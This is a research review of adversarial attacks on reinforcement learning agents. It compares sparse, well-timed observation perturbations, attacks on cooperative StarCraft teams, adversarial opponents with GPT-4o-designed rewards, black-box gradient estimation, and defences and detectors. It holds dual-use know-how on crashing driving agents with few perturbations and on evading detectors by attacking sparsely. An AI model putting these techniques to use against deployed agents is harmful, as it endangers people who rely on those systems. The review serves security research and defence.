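In one ten-unit battle, the first strike made a unit walk forward into enemy fire. The attacker then selected a medic that could heal the unit, another that could shield it, and two that were shooting at the enemies attacking it. When the experimenters instead selected the four units whose observations were closest to the target's, they left out the medic and the shielding unit, and those two saved the target. Across two maps, choosing by distance did less damage than choosing by expected response. Both versions struck the same number of agents, so the comparison is a good test of how much the choice of agents matters.

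The comparison with other attacks is less even. Lee and colleagues gave every attack the same number of time steps, but Wolfpack can change several agents' actions at each of the last three steps of a strike, while the main baseline, Yuan and colleagues' evolved attackers, each strike one agent at a time. The table shows how often an ordinary QMIX team won, averaged over five training runs.

| Team | Actions changed in four steps, Wolfpack | Actions changed in four steps, evolved attackers | Wins without attack | Wins, evolved attackers | Wins, Wolfpack |
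|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 4 | 4 | 99.2% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3 stalkers | 4 | 4 | 99.2% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 7 | 4 | 98.0% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 8 marines | 10 | 4 | 97.6% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | 13 | 4 | 99.1% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| 1 medic, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 13 | 4 | 99.2% | 70.6% | 10.4% |

Across the six maps, the team won an average of 69.6% of battles against the evolved attackers and 39.4% against Wolfpack. But the biggest gaps were on maps where Wolfpack changed two or three times as many actions as the evolved attackers. On the two maps where both attacks changed the same number, Wolfpack did much more damage than the evolved attackers to the marines but less to the stalkers. Some of Wolfpack's lead therefore probably comes from striking more agents.

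### Do teammates absorb errors or spread them?

An early paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), hypothesized that the cooperation that makes a team effective also makes it more vulnerable when one member fails. The StarCraft results support this for some teams, but also show that teammates can make up for much of that member's failure.

In the battles with 25 marines, Hu and Zhang changed one marine's actions about 38 times, and the team still won 69% of the time. When they spread half as many changes over five marines, the win rate fell to 17%. The other 24 marines could largely compensate for one that misbehaved through most of the battle, but the team could not compensate for brief failures by five. A team of three had too few marines to compensate and lost every battle after about four changes to one marine's actions.

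The roles of the attacked agents matter as well as their number. In the mixed team of nine, changing about four of the colossus's actions prevented nearly every win. When about 30 actions of a stalker and a zealot were changed instead, the team still won almost half its battles. An attacker with a small budget would therefore gain more by finding the unit that the team can't replace than by perfecting its timing against an ordinary one.

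Mguni and colleagues also found small teams harder to protect, which they attributed to a lack of spare members. Training with the Switcher raised a three-marine team's return by 115% but an eight-marine team's by only 9%. This fits that explanation, although the maps differ in more than team size.

How well a team compensates also depends on which attacks it has trained against. Teams that Lee and colleagues trained against the Wolfpack attack won 93.4% of battles under it, compared with 39.4% for ordinary teams. The units that the attacker left alone had learned to protect the target by moving in front of it. Teams trained against the evolved attackers won 87.5% of battles against those attackers but only 59.1% against Wolfpack. They had probably learned to cover for one failing member but not to cope when the helpers failed too.

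There is less evidence that errors spread from one agent to another. A unit in the wrong place changes what its teammates observe and may cause them to make mistakes. But the team also suffers because that unit has stopped fighting properly. Experimenters could separate the two effects by removing the unit from the battle. If the team did better without the unit than with it under attack, the attacked unit would be harming its teammates. Neither Hu and Zhang nor Lee and colleagues report such a test.

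The spread of an attack from one agent to others is clearer when agents pool their data. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards and learn together. If all the agents have the same options, an attacker who targets only one of them can make the whole group choose a particular option in nearly every round, and the tampering needed per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. If the agents have different options, the total tampering needed to force a particular choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds. These agents are still learning, however, so false data can build up in their estimates, which can't happen in a trained team with fixed networks.

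### Attacking as another player

An attacker can also harm an agent by playing against it. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, trained such attackers with a method called ARCS. Three of the tasks were simulated physical contests, such as sumo wrestling, and three involved highway driving.

Unlike input perturbation, this type of attack leaves the victim's observations accurate. The attacker changes the true situation through its own moves, for example by pushing an opponent or cutting in front of a car. It doesn't need to be able to tamper with the victim's sensors, but the method assumes that it can see what the victim observes. Because the attacker is present at every step and affects what the victim sees even by standing still, the attack has no schedule or rate in the sense used for perturbations.

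The language model, GPT-4o, writes the attacker's reward function but doesn't play the game or choose when to attack. In each round it proposes four candidates, and the experimenters briefly train an attacker with each. GPT-4o then compares the training results and uses the best candidate as the starting point for the next round. Four rounds were enough. The final sumo reward combined a score for the attacker's own balance with a score for unbalancing the opponent, and gave more weight to aggression as the attacker won more often.

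Jiang and colleagues find the critical states with a separate network, which at each state either leaves the victim's action alone or replaces it with a random one. They train this network to lower the victim's return as far as possible while keeping the number of replacements between two limits, and they treat the states where it replaces the action as critical. They then train the attacker further, with a bonus in those states for moves that only slightly change what the victim observes next but greatly change what it does next.

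The table shows how often the attacker succeeded at each stage. The earlier method, the stronger of the paper's two baselines, uses the same general objective against every victim. The last three columns come from a separate check, in which the experimenters replaced some of the victim's actions with random ones and recorded how often the victim failed.

| Task | Success, earlier method | Success, language-model reward | Success, with critical states added | Victim fails, no replacements | Victim fails, random moments | Victim fails, critical states |
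|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 51% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| Blocking a runner | 74% | 80% | 85% | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Penalty kicks | 80% | 87% | 91% | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Highway merge | 38% | 53% | 60% | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Highway exit | 41% | 51% | 55% | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Highway cut-in | 33% | 51% | 54% | 41% | 46% | 68% |

The language model's rewards raised the success rate by 6 to 18 percentage points over the earlier method, and the critical states added another 3 to 7 points. Part of that second gain may come simply from training longer, because the comparison is between the attacker before and after the extra training.

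The check with random actions is better evidence about timing because it replaced the same number of actions at random moments as at critical ones. Replacing actions at random moments raised the victim's failure rate by 3 to 6 points, while replacing them at critical moments raised it by 23 to 35. But replacing an action requires direct control of the victim, which the ARCS attacker never has, so the attacker can recognise a critical moment and still fail to provoke a mistake.

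## How few perturbations are enough, and what do the counts assume?

Researchers have crashed a simulated car with one perturbation and made an agent miss the ball in Pong with two. Others needed nearly a hundred to win a whole game. The table lists the main results against single agents. Sun and colleagues developed the Critical Point Attack and the Antagonist Attack, Qu and colleagues developed the minimalistic attack, and Fan and colleagues developed the driving attacker in *Less is More*.

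| Attack | Task and victim | Steps perturbed | Episode length | Limit on each perturbation | Access to the victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Point Attack | TORCS, DDPG | 1 | 400 | none stated | weights and data from its training | lower average return, usually a crash |
| Critical Point Attack | Pong and Breakout, A3C | 2 | probably one rally | none stated | weights and data from its training | lower average return |
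| Antagonist Attack | Pong and Breakout, A3C | 3 per life | not stated | none stated | weights, practice episodes, rewards | lower average return |
| Antagonist Attack | four MuJoCo robots, PPO | 1 to 5 | up to 1,000 in the standard tasks | none stated | weights, practice episodes, rewards | lower average return |
| Minimalistic attack | Breakout, DQN | about 6 | about 535 | one pixel, any grey level | action probabilities | score falls from 224 to 13.7 |
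| Driving attacker, FGSM | left turn; PPO, SAC, TD3 and FNI-RL | 2.0 to 2.8 on average | at most 30 | ε, value not given | gradients, practice episodes | collision in 88% to 96% of episodes |
| Trained timing (Yu and colleagues) | Pong, DQN | about 97 | about 2,500 | 0.01 per pixel, newest frame only | weights, practice episodes, rewards | victim loses every point |
| Strategically timed attack (Lin and colleagues) | five Atari games; DQN and A3C | 25% of steps | varies | 0.007 | weights | same average return as attacking every step |

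### Why the counts are hard to compare

Sun and colleagues counted perturbations per life, which in Pong means per point. Their Critical Point Attack used 2 per point and their Antagonist Attack used 3, so making the victim lose all 21 points would take 42 and 63 perturbations at those rates. Yu and colleagues' attacker did make its victim lose all 21 points, with about 97 perturbations, or fewer if the attacked games were shorter than normal ones. That is roughly twice the Critical Point Attack's total for a full game, a much smaller gap than comparing 97 with 2 suggests.

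In Breakout, a similar conversion to perturbations per game reverses the order. With five lives per game, the Critical Point Attack would need about 10 perturbations and the Antagonist Attack about 15, compared with six for the minimalistic attack. This comparison is rough because the victim agents differed.

The attacks rank differently again by attack rate. The rate is 0.25% for the planner in TORCS and about 1.1% for the minimalistic attack. The driving attacker's count is just as low, but its episodes are very short, so its rate is higher. Fan and colleagues put it at about 10%, based on the limit of 30 steps, although most attacked episodes end earlier in a crash.

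Their results allow an estimate of the real episode length. At each step, the victim earns its speed divided by 15 metres per second, and it loses 1 point for a crash. Under the FGSM attack, the PPO victim averaged 13.46 metres per second, or about 0.9 points per step, and collected 15.65 points after an average deduction of 0.96 for crashes. The episodes therefore lasted about 18.5 steps, and 2.51 perturbations amount to an attack rate of about 14%. The same calculation gives 17.4 steps for the attacker that perturbed every step, which matches its average of 17.42 perturbations. By this estimate, the driving attacker perturbed a much larger share of steps than Yu and colleagues' attacker in Pong, which perturbed 3.9%.

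Time steps also differ in length. An Atari agent that acts every four frames holds each wrong action for 67 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues assumed that a MuJoCo step takes about 4 milliseconds and concluded that the antagonist could defeat a robot within five steps, or 20 milliseconds. But in the standard version of HalfCheetah, each step covers 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so five steps last 250 milliseconds. The 4 milliseconds may be the time the computer took to simulate a step.

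When the victim sees a stack of recent frames, the perturbation count depends on where the attacker tampers. Altering the network's input at one step affects one decision. If the attacker alters a frame before the agent stores it, a four-frame stack keeps that frame for the next three steps, so it can influence four decisions.

The studies also define success differently. A collision is a yes-or-no outcome, but Sun and colleagues judged success by how far the average return fell, without setting a threshold for success. A stricter standard could add a step or two to their counts.

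#### The size of each perturbation

An attacker needs fewer perturbations if each one reliably produces the intended action. Fan and colleagues limited the size of their perturbations, and some failed, so the attacker had to perturb the agent again. Sun and colleagues set no limit and relied on the C&W method to succeed every time. In TORCS, an unlimited perturbation could change the sensor readings to place the car on the wrong side of the road. A crash after such a reading would be evidence that false sensor data is dangerous, but not that the network has an unusual weakness.

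Even stated limits on perturbation size are hard to compare, because the comparison depends on how size is measured. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the minimalistic attack may change its one pixel by up to 1, while Yu and colleagues' attacker changes all 7,056 pixels of a frame by at most 0.01 each. The minimalistic attack's limit is a hundred times larger if size means the largest change to any pixel, but only about a fifth larger (1 versus 0.84) if size means the square root of the summed squared changes.

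### Data and access

The Critical Point Attack has the lowest counts in the table and the most demanding preparation. Sun and colleagues trained its prediction model on about 20 million frames from the victim's own training and tested it on another 5 million. Someone with a simulator could collect that many frames, but an outsider would not normally have access to the victim's training run.

Recordings of the trained agent might not be good enough to train the attacker's prediction model. A driving agent that is still learning often leaves the road, so its training data probably contains many crashes and near-crashes. A trained agent seldom gets into such states, so a model that learned only from its driving would have little basis for predicting them, even though they are the states the attacker most needs to predict.

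For Pong and Breakout, the model predicts the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image. An attacker who can read that memory at every step has probably already broken into the machine running the game, and may have easier ways to make the victim lose.

The other attacks need different kinds of preparation, and each divides its computation differently between waiting and attacking:

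| Attack | Preparation | Work at every step while waiting | Extra work to perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Point Attack, TORCS | about 20 million frames of the victim's training | 603 predictions | C&W optimisation |
| Antagonist Attack, MuJoCo | 8 million frames of practice | one pass through a network | C&W optimisation |
| Minimalistic attack | none | one query to the victim | up to 400 queries |
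| Driving attacker | 12,000 steps of practice | one pass through the victim and one through the attacker | one gradient for FGSM, several for PGD |
| Trained timing (Yu and colleagues) | 200 million frames of practice | one pass through a network | one gradient |

#### Is *Less is More* a black-box attack?

Fan and colleagues describe their attack as black-box and assume that the attacker sees the victim's observations and actions but doesn't know its architecture, weights or gradients. However, they craft the perturbations with FGSM and PGD, which both need gradients. Such an attacker could take gradients from a substitute network, but Fan and colleagues don't describe one, and their algorithm takes the victim's policy as an input.

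The results also suggest that the attacker had white-box access to the victim. The perturbations worked almost as well as overriding the victim's acceleration directly, whereas perturbations transferred from a substitute mostly failed in three of the four games Yu and colleagues tested. Most likely, only the timing and the choice of target action were black-box, and the perturbations came from the victim's own gradients.

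A real black-box version might not be much harder. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated gradients by finite differences. The attacker queries the victim once with one input raised slightly and once with it lowered, then uses the difference between the two outputs to estimate that input's part of the gradient. At two queries per input, one estimated gradient would take 52 queries for the driving victim, which has 26 inputs, and 14,112 for an 84 by 84 image.

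Query access is still a strong assumption. Pan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could have it if a company ships a working copy of the agent to customers or offers it as an online service. With a shipped copy, the attacker could practise offline for as long as necessary. An online service might return only the chosen action, which would be too little information for the minimalistic attack.

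Pan and colleagues also attacked a real camera-steered toy robot by placing a printed perturbation in its view. With the patch directly in front, the robot took the attacker's target action from 55% of the viewing angles when they made the patch using the victim's gradients, and from 50% when they used only queries. Once the patch exists, the attack needs no access to the robot's software. But a printed patch stays in view, so the attacker can't limit the attack to a single critical time step.

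### Can the attacker compute a perturbation in time?

He and colleagues measured how long several attacks take to produce one perturbation on a computer with two high-end graphics cards. In Pong, FGSM averaged 5.3 milliseconds and the strategically timed attack 13.4, both well under the 67 milliseconds an Atari agent has per action. Their own method took 1.56 milliseconds because it generates a perturbation in a single pass through a network.

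These averages are the total time divided by the number of perturbations. For a sparse attack, the total includes time spent on steps where the attacker decided to wait, so the average can be high even when every decision is quick. The longest time for any one decision would be a better test of real-time use, since a late perturbation is useless.

Sun and colleagues give no timings for the Critical Point Attack, but its C&W search is more likely than its 603 predictions per step to make it too slow. A full search of 200,000 gradient steps would take more than three minutes at a millisecond each. The predictions are probably less of a problem because the prediction network has only four hidden layers and a graphics card can process all 200 steering angles together. Stopping the C&W search earlier would make it less reliable, and the attack needs that reliability to succeed by perturbing only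 one or two steps.

Black-box attacks on images are even slower. Pan and colleagues considered finite differences too slow for real-time use and tried to reduce the number of queries. Their method estimates the gradient at some random pixels, keeps the pixels where it is large, examines their neighbours and repeats. They tested it in TORCS with image input and ε at 0.05. The table shows the reward the victim collected in its first 500 frames.

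| Method | Queries per image | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 571.4 |
| White-box FGSM | – | 5.8 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 |
| Sampled pixels, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 |
| Sampled pixels, 20 rounds | about 2,040 | 89.8 |
| Sampled pixels, 40 rounds | about 3,510 | 43.2 |

The sampling method used a quarter as many queries as full finite differences and did nearly as much damage. But 3,510 queries would still take 3.5 seconds at a millisecond each.

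To make black-box attacks fast enough, Pan and colleagues computed one perturbation from the opening frames and added it to every later frame. When they computed it from the first 60 frames with full finite differences, the reward fell to 27.4. The attack perturbed close to 100% of frames, so it wasn't sparse, but a sparse attacker could prepare a perturbation the same way and save it for the critical moment. The experiment doesn't show how often that would work, because the victim received the perturbation hundreds of times and a few successes may have been enough to lower the reward.

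Pan and colleagues picked 12 of the 60 opening frames by the variance of the victim's action values. Using the frames with the highest variance reduced the reward to 30.3, compared with 302.5 for the frames with the lowest. A score for how important a moment is can therefore help an attacker craft perturbations as well as time them.

They also state, as a mathematical result, that perturbing a higher-variance step lowers the expected return at least as much as perturbing a lower-variance one. This can't hold without further assumptions. If six actions are worth 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is 0.14 and the worst mistake lowers the expected return by 1. If they are worth 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is higher, at 0.20, but the worst mistake lowers the expected return by only 0.9.

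### Regular schedules and linked perturbations in 2026

Two studies from 2026 show that researchers still often test attacks without searching for the best moments to perturb the agent. In one of them, ARB4WM, Zhang and colleagues perturbed Dreamer-family agents, which have memory, on fixed schedules: every frame, the first or second half of an episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame.

The comparison used four simulated control tasks, with 20 runs per setting. The robustness score averages the agent's performance over several perturbation sizes, including zero, and a score of 1 means the maximum performance at every size. The table shows two of the four agents. The "optimised" columns average the results for five types of gradient-based perturbation, and the "noise" columns show the effect of random changes.

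| Schedule | R2-Dreamer, optimised | R2-Dreamer, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, optimised | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every 2nd frame | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Every 4th frame | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th frame | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

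Perturbing every fourth frame did little more harm than random noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clean frames let the agent correct its memory before the next perturbation. Lin and colleagues perturbed the same share of steps, but at chosen moments, and did as much damage as an attack on every step. Timing may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different victims and tasks. Running the strategically timed attack on the Dreamer agents at a 25% rate would test the effect of timing directly.

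Three of the schedules perturb half of all frames, so comparing them shows the effect of timing at a fixed rate. Perturbing the first half did slightly more harm than perturbing alternate frames, and perturbing the second half did the least. One reason is that a late attack can't reduce the reward the agent has already earned. Perturbing alternate frames never affects two steps in a row, which rules out attacks that depend on consecutive mistakes.

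Zhang and colleagues describe another recent method, WMAttack, which automatically searches for strong attacks on agents of this kind by varying the schedule, the type of attack, the size of the perturbations and other settings. ARB4WM keeps the schedules fixed to compare agents under the same conditions.

The advantage-based temporal attack of He and colleagues perturbs every step. Its Transformer uses the last 5, 10 and 20 steps to produce a perturbation that follows on from the earlier ones. It also receives an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much more damage a perturbation can do than is typical in that state. He and colleagues trained it on 40,000 recorded episodes from four existing attacks and random noise.

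In Breakout, the method cut a DQN victim's score from 356 to 6.6, while FGSM at every step cut it to 34 and the strategically timed attack cut it to 58. In Pong, all three attacks nearly always succeeded, so there was little room for improvement. The method depends heavily on good training examples. When He and colleagues trained it only on weak random attacks in Seaquest, the victim's score hardly fell, from 2,385 to 2,326.

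They attribute its success partly to the links between perturbations. In one test, replacing the three time windows with an ordinary attention mechanism weakened the attack on most of the five simulated robots. But both versions had access to earlier steps, so the test doesn't show how much that access helps.

He and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both discuss the Critical Point Attack but didn't run it in their comparisons, so neither study provides an independent check on the one-step and two-step results. Researchers have tested the strategically timed attack more widely. Against DQN victims in Pong, it lowered the score to −11.4 in Yu and colleagues' experiments and to −17.9 in He and colleagues'. The attack clearly works outside its original study, but He and colleagues report scores and not the number of steps perturbed, so their results don't show how few steps it needs.

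### Victims trained to resist perturbations

All the victims in the first table had ordinary training. That apparently includes the FNI-RL driver, since Fan and colleagues don't describe any training against perturbations.

He and colleagues tested timed attacks in Pong against three defences: training the victim on perturbed observations, penalizing it for changing its actions under small perturbations, and training it as one side of a game against an attacker. The table gives the victim's score, averaged over DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents. EDGE fits a statistical model to find the important steps of an episode, then crafts perturbations with the C&W method.

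| Attack | Standard training | Perturbed observations | Penalty for changed actions | Game against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 19.7 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| FGSM, every step | −20.2 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Value rule | −18.0 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 17.4 |
| Strategically timed attack | −14.0 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| EDGE | −15.9 | 4.1 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Advantage-based temporal attack, every step | −20.4 | −9.6 | −5.6 | −7.7 |

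The two threshold rules easily beat the standard victims but barely affected the hardened ones. Poor timing probably wasn't the reason, because FGSM failed even when it perturbed every step. Choosing a better moment doesn't help if the perturbation can't change the victim's action. The temporal attack still won most points against the hardened victims, so they remained vulnerable to stronger perturbations.

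EDGE comes closest to testing well-timed attacks on hardened agents. It cut the score of the PPO agent trained on perturbed observations from 21.0 to −3.0, but the score of a TRPO agent trained with the game-based defence fell only from 19.1 to 18.4. A timed attack can therefore defeat some hardened agents. It is unclear how many steps EDGE needed, so these results aren't evidence that one to five would be enough.

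Hardened victims may still have weak moments, because a defence can resist most perturbations and still fail on a few unusual screens. An attacker who perturbs at random would rarely find these screens, but one who trains against the hardened victim could learn to wait for them. Testing this would require training a new attacker against each defended victim. The tests described earlier don't settle the question. Li and colleagues used a score that mixes damage with success and attack rates, and Wei and colleagues measured the driver's resistance to attacks at every step.

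Another defence is to clean the observations. He and colleagues applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Hardly any of the timed attacks succeeded against it, and even under EDGE the four victims averaged 16.6. A filter would probably also remove the minimalistic attack's single altered pixel. But these results may be too favourable, since an attacker who knows about a filter can design perturbations that it won't remove. Zhang and colleagues found that filters and image compression restored part of the agents' performance, but that much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker took the defence into account.

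### Are fewer perturbations harder to detect?

Sun et al. and Fan et al. both justify sparse attacks by arguing that frequent perturbations are easier to detect, but neither group ran a detector.

He and colleagues ran two detectors on 1,000 perturbed frames from each attack. In Pong, the first detector caught 83% of the FGSM frames, 69% of those from the strategically timed attack, 63% from EDGE and 45% from the temporal attack. The second caught 77%, 68%, 71% and 35%, in the same order. These rates measure how often a detector catches individual perturbed frames, so they don't establish whether an episode with two perturbed frames is harder to recognise as an attack than one with hundreds.

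The detection rates show that an attack with few perturbations can still be detected. If a detector catches 69% of perturbed frames and its errors are independent, it will catch at least one of two perturbations about 90% of the time.

But detectors also raise false alarms, and He and colleagues don't report their detector's false alarm rate. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of clean frames. It would then raise about four false alarms in a 400-step episode without any attack. Two perturbations would add an average of 1.4 alarms, while an attack on every step would cause about 276. If the defender stops the agent only after 20 alarms, the sparse attack would go undetected.

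A defender would do much better by acting on each alarm immediately, for example by replacing the suspicious frame with the last trusted one. An occasional false alarm would do little harm. A single perturbation would then get through 31% of the time, and two consecutive perturbations would both get through only about 10% of the time. An attack that depends on a few precisely timed perturbations would be fragile against this defence, because the attacker would have few chances to make up for a blocked one.
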